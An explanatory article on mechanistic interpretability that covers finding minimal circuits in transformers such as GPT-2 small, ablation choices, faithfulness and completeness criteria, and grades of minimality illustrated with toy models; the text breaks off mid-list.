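# Finding the smallest set of components or features that produces a model's behavior

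## The search problem: which parts of a model are enough for a behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks, with the aim of restating them as algorithms a person can follow. A large network does many things, so researchers usually pick one narrow behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the set of parts that produces it, called a circuit. To test a circuit, they switch off everything outside it and check whether the behavior remains. Finding the smallest circuit that passes this test is a search problem, and it is hard because there are so many sets of parts to try and several quite different sets may pass.

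Researchers want small circuits mainly because people have to read them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write that researchers commonly treat smaller circuits as easier to interpret. A short list of parts also shows engineers where to edit a model that makes mistakes. Researchers also want small circuits for auditing. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two networks can behave identically and still compute their answers differently. An auditor who suspects a hidden mechanism behind good behavior therefore has to look inside the network.

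### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. In total, it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

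Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Because the stream is a sum, it is possible to write out every contribution separately. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, express the output of the i-th layer as

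yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the initial vector for the token and fᵢ is the function that the layer computes. Each term in the bracket is a connection from an earlier part of the model to a later one. The same expansion works for individual heads and MLP blocks. Drawing these components as nodes and the connections as edges gives the model's computational graph. Components many layers apart still share an edge, since nothing between them has to pass the information along.

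*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them lead into attention heads. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws information from, and the value determines what it copies. Each earlier component therefore has three edges to each head, which gives 31,320 edges. Edges into MLP blocks add 1,014, and edges into the final output add 157. Other conventions give slightly different totals, and researchers can also use a finer graph whose nodes are single neurons or learned features.

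### Fixing the behavior

Researchers can test whether a set of components is enough for a behavior only if they can measure that behavior as a number. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher collects prompts that bring out the behavior, chooses a metric for how strongly the model shows it, and prepares counterfactual prompts, which resemble the originals but lack the information that drives the behavior.

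The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their counterfactual prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name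 repeats and no answer is correct.

The choice of counterfactual limits what an experiment can find. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden. Comparing the two can reveal components that handle the politician's identity, but not those that encode that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

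### Switching components off

The parts of a network have no natural "off" value, so researchers turn a part off by replacing its value with one they choose. This is called ablation, and it has three common versions.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggested that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, so zeroing the output would remove that offset along with information about the prompt. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name repeats. They therefore averaged over the three-name prompts.

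Interchange ablation replaces a component's value with the one it had on one counterfactual prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing an argument that replacing values with zeros or averages pushes the model too far from states it could reach. Hanna and colleagues also use it, though they consider averages a reasonable alternative in practice.

The choice of replacement value can change which circuit looks best, and a circuit that is enough under one value may not be enough under another. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited published circuits to produce many alternatives of equal size, then compared them in pairs using the usual score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model. On the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. When the score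 was computed with interchange ablation, the better-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs, compared with 53.4% under zero ablation. They always measured performance on the new prompts with interchange ablation, so some of this gap may simply reflect disagreement between the two kinds of ablation.

Some researchers ask for a standalone circuit, which still performs the task when every other connection is set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits found with the gentler replacements typically fail this test, because the substituted values still contain much of the original information.

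### Patching in two directions

Interchange ablation is one use of a more general technique called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the technique into three runs. In the first two, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted (counterfactual) prompt, storing every activation. In the third, the experimenter runs the model on one of the prompts, overwrites a chosen component with its stored value from the other, and observes the output.

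Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behavior needs the component. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose that component C combines the outputs of A and B, and only C feeds the model's output. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), noising either A or B breaks the behavior, while denoising just one of them restores nothing. If C needs only one input (an OR gate), noising A or B alone has no effect, while denoising either one restores the behavior.

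Denoising can also make a single late component look like the whole explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron, which combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its stored value already includes the head's contribution. The usual test of a circuit avoids this error by noising everything outside the circuit at once and letting the circuit recompute its own activations. If the circuit omits the head, the neuron receives a corrupted input.

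### The circuit that researchers found by hand

Wang and colleagues located the IOI circuit by working backward from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. For this they developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections and so excludes effects that pass through other heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

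| Class | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name mover heads away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
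| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the score of that name down |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name mover heads are ablated |

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit but left the MLP blocks running. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. In a separate check, the model could no longer do the task once they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The circuit's 26 heads are therefore enough only if the MLP blocks keep running.

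The 26 heads are not the smallest set that works. A reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads, and with fewer duplicate token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues kept the extra heads because they wanted to account for everything the model uses.

If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that did this, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. They acknowledge that someone could have come up with these prompts without the circuit.

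### The formal problem

Let G be the computational graph and let C be a subset of its components or edges. Write F(C) for the average value of the metric when everything outside C is ablated, so that F(G) is the value for the intact model. Given a tolerance ε, the task is to find

the smallest C such that |F(C) − F(G)| ≤ ε.

For IOI, F(G) is 3.56 and F(C) is about 3.10 for the circuit found by hand, so the circuit passes if ε is 0.5 and fails if ε is 0.4. A smallest passing set always exists, because the number of subsets is finite and the full model passes.

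When C is a set of edges, Hanna and colleagues compute F(C) by running the model and giving each node its senders' current outputs along edges in C, and their stored outputs from the corrupted run along all other edges. A sender's current output may differ from its output in the intact model, because the sender's own inputs may include corrupted values.

Papers state this problem in different ways. Hadad and colleagues allow any yes-or-no test of whether a circuit matches the model, and call a passing circuit "cardinally minimal" if no smaller circuit anywhere in the graph passes. Bhaskar and colleagues instead fix how small the circuit must be and minimize the divergence between its predictions and the model's. Published definitions often require a circuit to be minimal. For example, the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs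 responsible for a task. But Heimersheim and Nanda say that in practice researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest.

One reason for this modesty is the size of the search. With 32,491 edges, GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Restricting the search to whole heads still leaves 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Larger models and finer graphs have even more edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each token position its own copy of every component, which raises the average number of edges for IOI prompts to about 590,000 in GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

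Testing every subset is possible only after narrowing the candidates. A study by He and colleagues took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 16,384 subsets on IOI. This identified exactly the smallest set among those heads with a success rate above 90%. For each subset, they copied the chosen heads' outputs from a prompt with another answer, left the rest of the model running, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. This test shows which heads can carry the answer at the last step, but not which heads could produce it with everything else ablated.

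### A toy model with four components

A very small example shows where the difficulty lies even when the search is trivial. Take a model with four components, a, b, c and d, each with the value 1 when clean and 0 when ablated. The output is

min(1, a + b) × c.

The intact model outputs 1. Components a and b are interchangeable, since either one brings the first factor to 1. Component c is necessary, and d has no effect. Six of the 16 possible subsets keep the output at 1, namely those that contain c and at least one of a and b, with or without d. The smallest are {a, c} and {b, c}, and since they are the same size, size is no reason to prefer one to the other.

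Finding either of the smallest sets, {a, c} or {b, c}, requires testing components in combination. Noising only a or only b leaves the output unchanged because the other is still there. Noising c breaks the output, but c by itself is not enough to produce it. Denoising a single component in a fully corrupted run also fails, because the output depends on having c together with a or b.

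## Testing whether a set is sufficient and complete

In the toy model, {a, c} and {b, c} both reproduce the output, but each leaves out a component that could replace one it includes. Running a circuit with everything else switched off cannot reveal this omission. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 small when they ablated all three name mover heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which later researchers have used, revised and criticized.

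### The three criteria

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the score defined earlier, here the average logit difference. C∖K means C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every K ⊆ C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and the full model, then compares the results. If the model then performs better, it contains something useful that the circuit lacks. The minimality test is meant to exclude components that never make a difference. It allows removing a set K of other components first because some useful components, such as backup heads, matter only after others are gone.

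Faithfulness takes one comparison to check, but completeness is much harder because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for choices of K that would produce a large gap. They first tried removing ten random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, but neither approach produced a large gap. They then built K greedily, at each step adding whichever of a few randomly chosen heads increased the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

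So the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own definition, though only the greedy search for K showed this. It is also hard to tell what is missing, because they could not interpret most of the sets that the search found. One of these sets combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The reduced circuit, which lacks the backup and negative heads, did worse on the easier checks, where removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it is incomplete. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large gaps.

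For minimality, each head needs only one set K that shows its effect, and the rest of the head's own class usually works. For example, the circuit scores 1.01 with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed and 0.24 with the fourth removed as well, a difference of about 22% of the intact model's score. Two of the backup heads have little effect, moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41 once the name mover and negative heads are removed. Wang and colleagues accepted every head because each reached at least 1%, but the formula itself doesn't set a threshold.

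### The criteria on the toy model

The toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, is small enough to check every K.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} or {b, c} | Yes | No | Yes |
| {a, b, c} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b, c, d} | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit {a, c} outputs 1, like the full model. Removing K = {a} from both leaves the circuit with only c, so it outputs 0, while the full model still has b and outputs 1. This is the largest possible gap, so {a, c} is incomplete.

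Adding b fixes this. The circuit {a, b, c} differs from the full model only by d, which has no effect, so the two agree for every K. The circuit also passes the minimality test. Removing c alone breaks the output. Removing a alone has no effect, but removing it after K = {b} changes the output from 1 to 0, and the same holds for b after K = {a}. Only d would fail the test, because removing it doesn't change the output for any K.

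The circuit that passes all three tests therefore has three components, although two are enough to produce the output. It does not meet stricter definitions of minimality, such as cardinal minimality. Completeness conflicts with these stricter definitions whenever a model has redundant parts. If ten components can each do a job alone, a smallest sufficient set includes one of them and a complete set includes all ten.

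The better choice depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to disable a behavior needs to know about every backup component, but the shorter list may be preferable for understanding one way the model produces the behavior.

### Counterexamples to the formulas

In a LessWrong post written for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, Niels and Iván show that the formulas can also give results that don't match the plain meaning of their names. In their example, node A does the task perfectly by itself, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The extra nodes cancel when both are present, but if only one of them is ablated (set to zero), the sum is wrong and the score drops from 1 to 0.

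The circuit {A, +1} scores 0, so it isn't faithful. It isn't complete either, because K can be the empty set, which reduces the completeness formula to the faithfulness formula. Deleting the +1 node leaves {A}, which is both faithful and complete, so removing a component can make an incomplete circuit complete. This can happen because the completeness formula only removes components from the circuit and doesn't measure whether adding some would help.

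The minimality test can pass a set that is not the smallest. The full set {A, −1, +1} is faithful and complete because it is the whole model, and it passes the minimality test because removing any one node drops the score to 0. But {A} also passes all three tests, with a third of the nodes. The minimality test checks nodes one at a time, so it does not detect that the −1 and +1 nodes can be removed together while keeping the set faithful. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should cover every subset of the circuit, which would require the heavy computation that Wang and colleagues were trying to avoid.

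The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the −1 and +1 nodes are treated as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting a useless component in two can therefore make a circuit pass the minimality test.

This example relies on zero ablation. Under mean ablation, a constant node would keep its value, and neither extra node would matter. But two components whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt and cancel each other would cause the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports seeing something similar in practice when pruning graphs of language model computations. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can ablate important ones whose effects happen to cancel, and so get almost any desired output from a very small circuit.

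### A simpler test of completeness

Many later papers use "completeness" for a different test, in which the researcher removes the circuit from the intact model and checks whether the task fails. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt this version, noting the concern that sampling too few sets K makes the original score unreliable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

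(F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated. The ideal value is 0, meaning that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use a measure called "kill", which equals one minus this fraction if the ablations are the same. Makou and colleagues call the property necessity.

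The new test needs only one extra measurement, but it is weaker than the original because it detects a missing backup only when the backup can still reach the output through parts outside the circuit. In the toy model, b can reach the output only through c. Removing {a, c} leaves b and d, and the output is 0, so the circuit passes even though it omits b. The set {c} also passes by itself. The original definition detects the omission of b because it removes a and leaves c running.

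Chen and colleagues work out the smallest sets that pass each test in a network of simple gates that feed directly into the output. They consider AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum the separate contributions of their inputs. Both the smallest faithful set and the smallest set that passes the removal test include every input to the ADDER gates. The faithful set also includes every input to the AND gates but only one input to each OR gate, while the set that passes the removal test includes every input to the OR gates but only one input to each AND gate. So the smallest circuit that passes one test can lack parts that the other requires.

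Removal can also do damage that has little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP block alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, but that block may well matter for almost everything the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average harm to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

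The cap keeps a circuit's score from rising further when ablating it does more damage than ablating every candidate. With the floor at zero, an improvement on one task can't offset harm to another.

### Turning faithfulness into a percentage

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit is F(C)/F(M). Many later papers, including those of Arora and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues, subtract the fully ablated score first:

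normalized faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. The two formulas agree when F(∅) is zero, but F(∅) can be nonzero. For example, if the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, the fully ablated model may give the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one. If F(∅) were −3.56 for IOI, the same circuit score of 3.10 would give a normalized faithfulness of 94%, although the gap between circuit and model would still be 0.46.

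The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, it can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that lower the model's performance on the task. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Adding components moved the scores toward 1, but slowly and unevenly. A circuit that scores 3.48 performs the task very well but describes the model poorly, so a measure that simply rewards higher values does not measure faithfulness.

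The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Averaging over all prompts first gives a ratio of averages, while dividing prompt by prompt first gives an average of ratios. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, the ratio of averages is 4/5, or 80%, and the average of ratios is (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. The circuit looks slightly weak by the first calculation and too strong by the second, and it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

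Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the average of ratios was substantially higher for the same circuit. They call the average of ratios the more natural measure in their online summary of the paper, but when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, the ratio can become extremely large. Some single prompts scored above 10,000%. The ratio of averages is more stable, but it lets prompts where the circuit overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread across prompts and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

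### Choosing the output metric

Logit difference is easy to interpret, but it compares only two tokens. If an ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, the logit difference stays the same even if a third word now has the highest logit. This matters for IOI because GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average, so about half goes to other tokens.

The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over the next token:

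D(M‖C) = Σ p_M(t) log [p_M(t) / p_C(t)]

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and p_M and p_C are the probabilities from the model and the circuit. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It doesn't require the researcher to mark any answer as right or wrong, and a mismatch on one prompt cannot cancel a mismatch on another.

These properties are useful in an automatic search. Conmy and colleagues tried using logit difference to guide theirs and found that, within a single run on IOI, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, well below and well above the model's own. If the goal is to match the model's score, the search removes some components when the circuit's score is too high but would keep the same ones when it is too low, so the final circuit depends on the order in which the search tries them. If the goal is to maximize logit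 difference, dropping the negative name mover heads raises the score, and their runs with this objective did miss those heads. Runs with KL divergence recovered them only when the search kept even connections with very small effects.

Conmy and colleagues judged KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried, though it did poorly on one of their tasks. It also penalizes changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the behavior, so some researchers prefer accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. But accuracy doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the top choice. Chen and colleagues report both metrics, as do Makou and colleagues.

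### How the ablation changes the score

By 2024, researchers were testing circuits in many slightly different ways. Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind every test:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, learned features |
| Unit of ablation | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt, random noise |
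| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Noising or denoising |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices throughout. They then tested published circuits again with different choices.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score changed greatly with the ablation method. Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads, which left all connections between the circuit's heads working, including those not in the description. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections too, the typical score rose from 87% to about 150%. A score of 100% would match the full model, so the circuit as described overshot the model and was less faithful than reported. Scores fell when ablations used values from single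 prompts instead of averages, and when they covered every token position.

The score rose as Miller and colleagues included more prompts in each average, and they needed only about four to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still favors particular wrong names, while an average over more prompts only erases the information.

Scores also varied with the wording of the prompts, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence (BABA, where A is the answer) than when it came second (ABBA). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in circuits found automatically. Circuits found on four sets of IOI prompts all scored higher on BABA, including the one found on ABBA itself, which scored 0.20 on BABA and −0.12 on ABBA.

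The Docstring circuit was found in a tiny attention-only model that fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers reported that the circuit answered correctly on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. They had specified token positions for the circuit but ignored them in the test. When Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, the score fell sharply. They concluded that the model does significant computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

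A third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy dropped to zero when Miller and colleagues ablated with values from another athlete's prompt instead of averages. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because ablating the whole model with averages leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy, while values from another prompt push it toward a different sport.

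Miller and colleagues concluded that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, even in models compiled from a known program, where the right circuit should be beyond dispute. One such model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The edge is needed under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under interchange ablation, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit using zero ablation but searched for it using interchange ablation, and all three of their search methods appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using interchange ablation and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered it perfectly.

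In their view, the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation helps define the task. For IOI, zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

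One reader of their online summary replied that a clear enough question has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behavior from scratch. Miller and colleagues accepted this as another way of putting their point. The reply makes the problem look more manageable, because a faithfulness score can be meaningful if the researcher specifies what information the ablation still supplies to the circuit. The term "mean ablation" isn't specific enough, since an average over IOI-like sentences preserves much more about the task than an average over ordinary web text.

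### How later work has responded

Some researchers now test their main result with several kinds of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Removing a particular group of attention heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt. That agreement is reassuring, but the test shows that the heads are necessary, not that they are sufficient. The study then applies the three IOI criteria. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its zero-ablation experiments using averages instead of zeros and reports how closely the results correlate.

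Faithfulness and removal tests can disagree. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studies attention heads that help language models with low-resource languages, and finds that faithfulness varies more under zero ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set labeled "Near-zero" was the most faithful on several languages, yet removing it did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. A set can evidently score well because the ablation switched off heads that were interfering with the task. Testing removal as well as faithfulness exposes such cases.

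*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks beyond average performance by searching for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions diverge most from the model's, measured by KL divergence. It finds that the IOI and Docstring circuits fail to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varies several settings of the search at once, obtains many different IOI circuits, and recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are.

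The choice of ablation remains a trade-off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models with most of their weights set to zero to make their circuits easier to read. In the paper's early experiments, activation patching made good scores much easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to much more complete ones. Even so, the paper's circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of a circuit's explanation. If the explanation is that a component detects whether a number is even, the tester replaces its activation on one even number with its activation on another, and the output should stay the same.

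## What "smallest" can mean, and when a smallest set is unique

Researchers who have chosen an ablation and a tolerance can still mean several things by calling a circuit minimal. The weakest meaning rules out very few circuits, while the strongest requires comparing the circuit with every other circuit in the model.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality. All of them apply to a circuit that already passes a chosen test of sufficiency.

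- Quasi-minimal: the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component makes it fail.
- Subset-minimal: no smaller set inside the circuit passes.
- Cardinally minimal: no smaller set anywhere in the model passes.

They illustrate the grades with a network of six nodes joined by XOR. The XOR of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, so two equal bits cancel out. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its nodes compute

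v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. A circuit passes the test if it outputs x₂ for every input when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

The node v₁ passes by itself, so {v₁} is cardinally minimal. The set {v₂, v₄} also passes, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither of its nodes passes alone, so it is subset-minimal, although it is twice the size of {v₁}.

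The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal. Removing any one node breaks the circuit, because removing v₁ leaves two nodes that cancel each other, and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which passes.

Of the network's 64 possible circuits, 16 pass the test. They divide up as follows:

| Grade | Circuits that meet it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All six nodes |
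| Locally minimal | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v₁} |

Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one node changes the output. The full network is a clearer example, because removing v₁ changes the output but removing v₆ does not.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They proposed it as a compromise, since an algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly even when stricter versions of the problem are intractable. In the earlier toy model, min(1, a + b) × c, the whole model {a, b, c, d} is quasi-minimal because removing c breaks it, even though d does nothing and a and b duplicate each other. All six of the toy model's sufficient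 sets are quasi-minimal for the same reason, so the label doesn't narrow the choice. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that quasi-minimal circuits can have many superfluous parts.

Local minimality closely resembles 1-minimality in software debugging, where engineers try to shorten an input that makes a program fail. Andreas Zeller calls such an input 1-minimal if removing any single piece makes the failure disappear.

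The minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit matches none of the four grades. It accepts {a, b, c} in the toy model, although that set isn't locally minimal, since it still works when only a is removed.

### Why adding a component can break a circuit

Local minimality and subset-minimality differ only when a circuit can fail after losing one component and pass again after losing more. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, which rules this out. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives "the set has at least K members" as an example of a monotonic condition and "the set has an odd number of members" as an example of one that isn't.

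The toy model's test is monotonic because extra components can only raise a + b or switch on c, and the output can't go above 1. The XOR network's test isn't monotonic, because {v₁} passes but {v₁, v₂} fails.

Ordinary ablation can cause the same problem in a model that adds and subtracts. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, three components p, q and r all output x when the input x is between 0 and 1, and the model computes

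p − q + r = x.

Under zero ablation, r alone outputs x and passes. Adding q, which contributes −x, reduces the output to x − x = 0, so the circuit fails. Adding p as well makes the circuit pass again.

A search that removes one component at a time makes no progress on this model, because removing any one component from the full set breaks it. Adding more pairs of components that cancel each other makes the result worse. With 100 such pairs and r, the search keeps all 201 components when one would be enough.

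Language models also have components that make the correct answer less likely, such as GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads. Adding them to a circuit that passes could make it fail. Adding helpful components can also make a circuit fail, because the usual test requires the circuit's score to be close to the model's, not just high. The model's IOI score is 3.56, so with a tolerance of 0.5, a circuit passes if it scores between 3.06 and 4.06. A circuit that scores 4.0 would fail after adding a head that raises its score by 0.2.

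### What greedy removal guarantees

The simplest way to look for a small circuit is greedy removal. It starts with the full model, goes through the components once in some order, and removes each one if the remaining set still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, this procedure always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the search ends with a circuit C, but some smaller set S inside C also passes. Pick a component v that is in C but not in S. The search kept v, so when it tried removing v, the remaining set must have failed. That set contained everything in C except v, and therefore all of S. Since S passes and the test is monotonic, the remaining set should also have passed.

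Without monotonicity, repeating the pass until no component can be removed guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, which may be as oversized as the 201-component example.

Even with a monotonic test, the result depends on the order. In the toy model, a search that tries a first removes it and ends at {b, c}, while one that tries b first ends at {a, c}. The order can also affect the size of the result. Suppose that the backup for a needs two parts, b₁ and b₂, so that the output is

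min(1, a + b₁ × b₂) × c.

If the search tests component a first, it removes a and ends at {b₁, b₂, c}. That circuit is subset-minimal, but {a, c} is smaller. Finding a cardinally minimal circuit therefore takes more than one greedy pass and can require a very large amount of computation.

Monotonicity also makes it easier to check whether an existing circuit is minimal. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) study a parallel problem about a classifier's input features instead of its internal components. They note that under a monotonic test, a set is subset-minimal if removing any one member breaks it, so local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. Checking a 26-head circuit would then take 26 tests, each with one head removed, instead of a test on every subset.

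### Making a test monotonic

For input features, monotonicity follows from the definition of sufficiency. Huang and colleagues count a set of features as sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take. Fixing one more feature only reduces the number of cases to check, so it can't undo the guarantee.

Hadad and colleagues extend this idea to circuits. Their test uses a set of inputs on which the circuit must match the model, called the input domain, and a set of inputs that supply replacement values for the ablated components, called the patching domain. The circuit has to stay within the tolerance for every input and every allowed replacement. They prove that the test is monotonic under two conditions:

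- The patching domain includes the whole input domain.
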